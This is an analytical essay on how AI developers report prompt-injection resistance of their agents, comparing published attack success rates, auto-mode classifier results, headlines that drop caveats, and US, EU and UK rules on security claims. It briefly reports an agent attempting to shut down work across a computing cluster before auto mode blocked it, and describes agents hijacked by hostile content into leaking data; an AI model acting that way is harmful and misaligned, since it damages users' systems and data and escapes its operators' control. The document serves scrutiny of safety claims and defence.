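The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. George Akerlof's work on used cars, which sellers understand better than buyers, explains one of these incentives. Suppose half of all vendors sell a well-secured agent that customers would value at $100 a month if they could recognise it, and the other half sell a poorly secured one worth $60. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay about $80. If good security raises a vendor's costs to $90, the careful vendor loses money on every sale and has to cut its security or leave the market. Every vendor still advertises security, because customers want it and the claim is easy to make. Anderson and Moore likewise concluded in a later survey that most users can't tell good security from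 bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code.

Certificates don't necessarily help, because one that is easy to get attracts the sellers who most need to look respectable. Anderson and Moore warn that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products picked at random. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

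*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the Financial Cryptography blog, disputes the used-car comparison's assumption that sellers know what they are selling. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. If sellers are as ignorant as buyers, both will settle for whatever sounds effective.

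Companies that sell agents fall between these two cases. Anthropic and OpenAI know test results that customers never see, but they don't know what next month's attacks will do. So they can overclaim sincerely, and forcing them to disclose everything they know would correct only some of the error.

### Rivals compared on one number

Buyers choosing between agents want comparable figures, which gives each vendor a reason to find a test on which its own figure looks best. Anthropic compared its 0% in auto mode with 5.83% for OpenAI's Codex. The age of the Codex version and the choice of model on which the attackers practised weaken the comparison, as does the difference in reasoning settings. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" and the Claude models at "high".

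More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model harder to hijack, so readers can't tell which company the test favoured by giving OpenAI's model the most time to reason. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports that, without safeguards, extended thinking cut the success rate of attacks in coding tasks from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in browser tasks from 17.8% to 31.5%. An effect of that size would not explain the whole difference between the companies' results, since about 200 times as many attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models when both ran without an automated check.

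A vendor can also improve a security score by making an agent so suspicious that it finishes less work. Anthropic accepted a worse score at least once rather than do this. It wrote in the Opus 4.8 system card that the model was slightly easier to hijack in coding tasks than Opus 4.7, even with safeguards, and defended this as a better balance between security and false alarms.

### Convenience features that need a safety case

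Auto mode sells because it lets people leave an agent unattended. Anthropic says in its announcement that auto mode makes a model such as Opus 5 "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". To sell that openly, the company has to show that removing the user's approval does no harm, so it begins its research needing a particular answer. This can affect which tests the company runs before the launch and which it leaves for later, even if nobody falsifies anything.

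The order of events gives some support to this worry. In the system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic said it was still setting up the live bug bounty for that model. Two weeks later, without any results from the bounty, it announced that auto mode would become the default. The company had other outside tests by then. On the day of the announcement, it also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier, which removed one reason to go without it.

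The announcement was also more flattering than Anthropic's engineering post in March. The engineers listed mishaps from the company's own use of agents and published the 17% miss rate. The August announcement describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, including an attempt to shut down work across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, but no dangerous actions that auto mode missed.

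One of Anthropic's customer stories claims more than its evidence supports. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included an action that the classifier had blocked, and Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't show either of these things, because it would still be 10% if every blocked action had been harmless and the classifier had only slowed legitimate tasks. To support the claim, Anthropic would have to report how many of the blocks were correct.

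### The price of publishing a bad figure

According to VentureBeat (2026), Anthropic published the highest attack success rates of any leading developer in spring 2026. The article led with the finding that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged.

Anthropic's system card confirms the number for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. It comes from a test in which professional attackers targeted the model in 129 browser environments, and it counts only the attempts that the model saw. Anthropic later ran a similar test on Opus 5. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards on, the number fell to 0.5%, and the share of environments with a successful attempt fell to 3.9%. Anthropic adds that the attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

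VentureBeat compared this with what three rivals had published.

| Developer | Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | 31.5% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Browser use; Anthropic also reported on coding, computer use and other tools |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model | Known attacks through connections to outside services |
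| Google (Gemini 3) | No figure | A general claim of stronger resistance |
| Meta (Llama) | 17.6% succeeded without protection, 1.75% with it | Separate filters on a public benchmark |

The comparison may be unfair to Meta because it leaves out Muse Spark, the model that had replaced Llama in April. The impression it gives also depends heavily on the choice of scale. OpenAI's score of 0.963 sounds reassuring, unlike 31.5%, but if that score is the share of attacks resisted, OpenAI's failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly 18 times as high.

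A company that tests its product harshly and publishes the result gives critics a number to quote. It can avoid this by publishing nothing. If companies expect to be quoted this way, each has a reason to test more gently or report less. VentureBeat counters this incentive by calling Anthropic's figure "the one solid piece of ground" in the comparison and telling buyers to treat any product without a published rate as untested. But buyers who read only the article's opening could easily conclude that Anthropic's browser agent was the least secure of the four.

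The 31.5% is also not the risk most users of the finished product faced, because Claude Cowork always runs with some safeguards. The figure matters more to developers who build their own products on the model. VentureBeat points out that developers who use the model directly don't get the browser safeguards, and advises them not to rely on the 0.5%.

Anthropic kept publishing unflattering figures but changed the results it set beside them. Its system card for Opus 5 repeats the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and adds 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5. In May, the second column of results covered the safeguards in the deployed products. In July, it covered auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. The company says it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. But neither column gave a rate for customers who used Cowork without auto mode, where probes scanned incoming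 content but there was no classifier.

Nor was the May system card as candid in its summary as in its tables. The summary admits that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, then says that adding safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". These are the results with safeguards and extended thinking:

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, single attempt | 0.43% | 2.09% |
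| Coding, at least one success in 200 attempts | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, single attempt | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Browser use, all attempts | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.8 did better only in the browser, where the attackers had practised on its predecessor. In the other two settings the safeguards left a clear gap, although the computer use test had only 14 scenarios. Anyone who read only the summary would have formed a more favourable view than the data supports.

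### How qualifications drop out

In late 2025, Anthropic published a chart of attacks on its browser agent. With improved safeguards, Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 1.4% of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rounded the figure to 1% but kept the warning, describing it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

Two results of zero from summer 2026, one from Anthropic's internal browser test and one from the evaluation by Trajectory Labs, became much broader claims as people repeated them.

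| Statement | Claim | Qualifications missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| System card, 24 July | No attack succeeded in 129 browser environments with auto mode on; 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards | Few; the card also warns about tests that use fixed attacks |
| The Decoder's headline on the card | Opus 5 "may have solved browser-based prompt injection" | Auto mode; Anthropic ran the test itself |
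| Announcement, 7 August | No attack in "an independent evaluation" succeeded against "any of our models" | Anthropic commissioned the evaluation; it covered three models |
| Thariq Shihipar's remark on the announcement | "defeating the lethal trifecta" | All of them |

The Decoder's headline credited the model with a result that came mostly from the safeguards. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more attacks than Opus 5 did, and almost a third of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. With auto mode on, the attack success rate was zero for all three. The article's second paragraph explains that the result depends on auto mode, but many people will have seen only the headline.

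Anthropic's phrase "any of our models" is accurate if it means the three models Trajectory Labs tested in auto mode, and the announcement names them further down. But Anthropic had other models, and two weeks earlier its system card had recorded two successful attacks on one of them, Opus 4.8. Both attacks succeeded with auto mode on, one with extended thinking and one without.

Shihipar made the broadest claim, in a joke on social media. An attacker can trick an agent into leaking private data only if all three parts of the lethal trifecta are present: the private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The dependable remedy is therefore to remove one, but auto mode leaves all three in place and tries to catch the attack. A joke deserves less scrutiny than a company statement, but the people who follow a product's engineers are often its customers. Willison (2026) quoted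 the joke alongside his own doubts.

The result could lose its conditions between the system card and the headline without anyone lying. Researchers wrote the system card for specialists, the product team needed a sentence that customers would remember, and a headline writer had room for about a dozen words. Conditions are least likely to be dropped when they are in the same sentence as the number, because anyone quoting the result has to cut them deliberately. Anthropic could have written, in one word fewer than the sentence it published: "With auto mode enabled, no attack in a commissioned evaluation succeeded against the three models tested."

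Critics also leave out details when they report findings. Willison wrote that Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time, but each variant was run only five times and succeeded in three or four. Three days later, Willison added and agreed with a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from a website. The attack still shows that auto mode isn't safe against hostile content, but it doesn't strictly contradict a measured rate of zero for prompt injection.

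### What American authorities have acted on

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against any claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The campaign group Free Press (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't have to prove that a particular customer was misled. Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them.

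Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it about 53% accurate on general writing, which is little better than tossing a coin. The FTC said the company had developed the underlying model to classify academic writing, then sold it for much broader use. An order that became final in August 2025 forbids Workado to advertise accuracy without reliable evidence, but imposes no fine.

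The FTC's list of AI cases also includes settlements with Evolv Technologies and IntelliVision. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and that a scanner at one school missed a knife later used to stab a student. The November 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, which the FTC considered false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Absolute claims like these are the easiest for a regulator to challenge, because a single failure can refute them.

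The closest case to a vendor's claim about an LLM came from Texas. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious fabrication. The state's attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Supporting it would have taken about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no serious errors. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no fine. It agreed that if it advertises such a measure, it will either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

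In 2020, investigators discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' widely used network software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief in 2023, alleging that a statement on the company's website had misdescribed its password rules, access controls and other practices while staff were discussing serious weaknesses internally. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the website statement continue. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same conduct. The company paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

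| Case | LLM product? | Claim about digital security? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Zoom, over its encryption (2020) | No | Yes | Order, no fine |
| SEC and SolarWinds (2023–2025) | No | Yes | Dropped |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies (2024) | Yes | No, accuracy | Settlement, no fine |
| FTC and Evolv (2024) | No | No, physical security | Order, some contracts cancellable |
| FTC and Workado (2025) | No, a detector of AI text | No, accuracy | Order, no fine |

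No American authority appears to have penalised a company for overstating how well an LLM product resists attack. Existing law covers such claims, as the Zoom case suggests, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A company with billions in revenue therefore mainly risks legal fees, some bad publicity and a duty to be more careful the first time it overstates its product's security.

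The cases are also slow. The SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds ended two years after it began and five years after the attack was discovered. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the model in question several times.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which describes how it would apply the law on deception to AI companies. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the statement concerns companies that steer a system's answers toward objectives users would not expect, such as an undisclosed ideology. It contains little about security claims. Wrong answers caused by technical limits are not a problem by themselves, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), so an agent that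 an attacker has tricked would fall outside the statement's main concern.

Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports the FTC's view that a smaller, later disclosure doesn't cure a prominent misrepresentation, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough. Anthropic's announcement called the Trajectory Labs evaluation "independent" before disclosing that Anthropic had commissioned it, and left its caveat about the remaining risk until near the end. The claim that no attack had succeeded was true, so this is probably not the kind of misrepresentation the FTC means. But a vendor that advertised an agent as immune to prompt injection could not expect a footnote to correct the claim.

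Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued mainly that it would make the government a judge of which answers are accurate, violating the constitutional protection of free speech. They also wrote that the FTC "retains ample authority" over companies' security representations and marketing claims. The FTC seems to agree, so vendors can't expect the dispute to weaken the rules on security claims.

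The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only tell companies how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, and would not bind anyone.

### European and British rules

EU law bans misleading commercial practices towards consumers and lets courts and authorities require traders to prove their factual claims. In 2025 Italy's competition authority used its consumer powers to investigate DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case after the company committed to clearer warnings. The case concerned the chatbot's accuracy rather than its security.

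A separate EU directive requires advertisements that compare competitors to do so objectively and on features that others can verify. Anthropic's comparison with Codex would be hard to verify for anyone who can't see the 72 scenarios, but no regulator or competitor appears to have challenged it.

The EU's AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. This is close to the statement of limits customers need, but the requirement doesn't apply yet, and most coding and browsing agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The EU has also extended its rules on defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide what safety people could expect from a product, they will consider how the company presented it, so bold safety claims could make it easier for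 people to win compensation.

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Advertisers must also hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. These powers are stronger than the FTC's over a first offence. But they mainly protect consumers, and the largest buyers of agents are businesses, which must rely on weaker rules and their own contracts. British authorities don't appear to have used either power against a claim about an LLM product's security.

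### Candour or vagueness

Fear of liability could make companies more honest, but it could also lead them to say less, as the SolarWinds ruling shows. The judge let the SEC pursue specific statements about passwords and access controls, but dismissed the SEC's claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their praise of the company's security was too general for investors to rely on. He also accepted the broad risk warnings in SolarWinds's filings. After this ruling, a lawyer could reasonably advise a client to replace a specific claim, such as "0.5% of attacks succeeded", with a general one, such as "we take security seriously".

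The Texas settlement has a similar weakness, because Pieces must define any measure it advertises but can comply by advertising none. In most of these cases, a company can be punished for publishing a false number but not for leaving one out. Security executives also warned the court in the SolarWinds case that using staff's internal messages as evidence would discourage staff from writing down problems, and a company that stops recording its weaknesses has nothing to disclose.

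But companies can also be punished for being vague about security problems they already know about. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies a total of nearly $7 million for playing down how the SolarWinds attack had affected them. One had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of actual intrusions, and another had described them only in generic terms. An AI developer runs the same risk if it tells investors its agents "could" be hijacked when somebody has already hijacked them. Anthropic's securities filing does give details of actual incidents.

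Holding vendors liable for the harm their products cause may work better than holding them liable for their claims. Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, which gave them a reason to protect their machines. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud spread. A vendor that had to pay when its agent leaked a customer's data would want an accurate estimate of how often that happens, whatever it told the public. Contracts that cap the vendor's liability leave most of that loss with the customer.

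The evidence so far, a few settlements and one abandoned lawsuit, suggests that the law deters the crudest false numbers but gives companies little reason to publish accurate ones. Nobody has measured whether LLM companies publish less after a case against another company.

### What customers and researchers can enforce

Large customers can demand security evidence that regulators don't require. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for the attack success rate on the specific kind of task their agent will do, with and without safeguards, and to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their own set-up. It also suggests requiring that the vendor has tested against adaptive attackers, that someone outside the company has tried to break the product, and that the product meets a set threshold in the buyer's own test before launch. A vendor that loses a contract because it has no figure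 is penalized for not reporting one, which no regulator in these cases has done.

Individual users have no such leverage, and many don't want it. People who turn off permission prompts for convenience, as many Claude Code users did, are unlikely to choose a product based on its attack success rate.

Researchers can challenge companies' security claims faster than regulators can. Rehberger's counterexample to Anthropic's August claims appeared within three weeks, and anyone with a subscription could have looked for it. Reputation also constrains the critics. Willison had predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026, and wrote in August that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. He has an interest in being right, but the deadline lets readers hold him to his prediction.

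Public criticism embarrasses a company but does not oblige it to correct anything. Anthropic updated its August announcement in October without mentioning Rehberger's attack. The announcement still includes the claim that no attack in an independent evaluation succeeded against any of the company's models.
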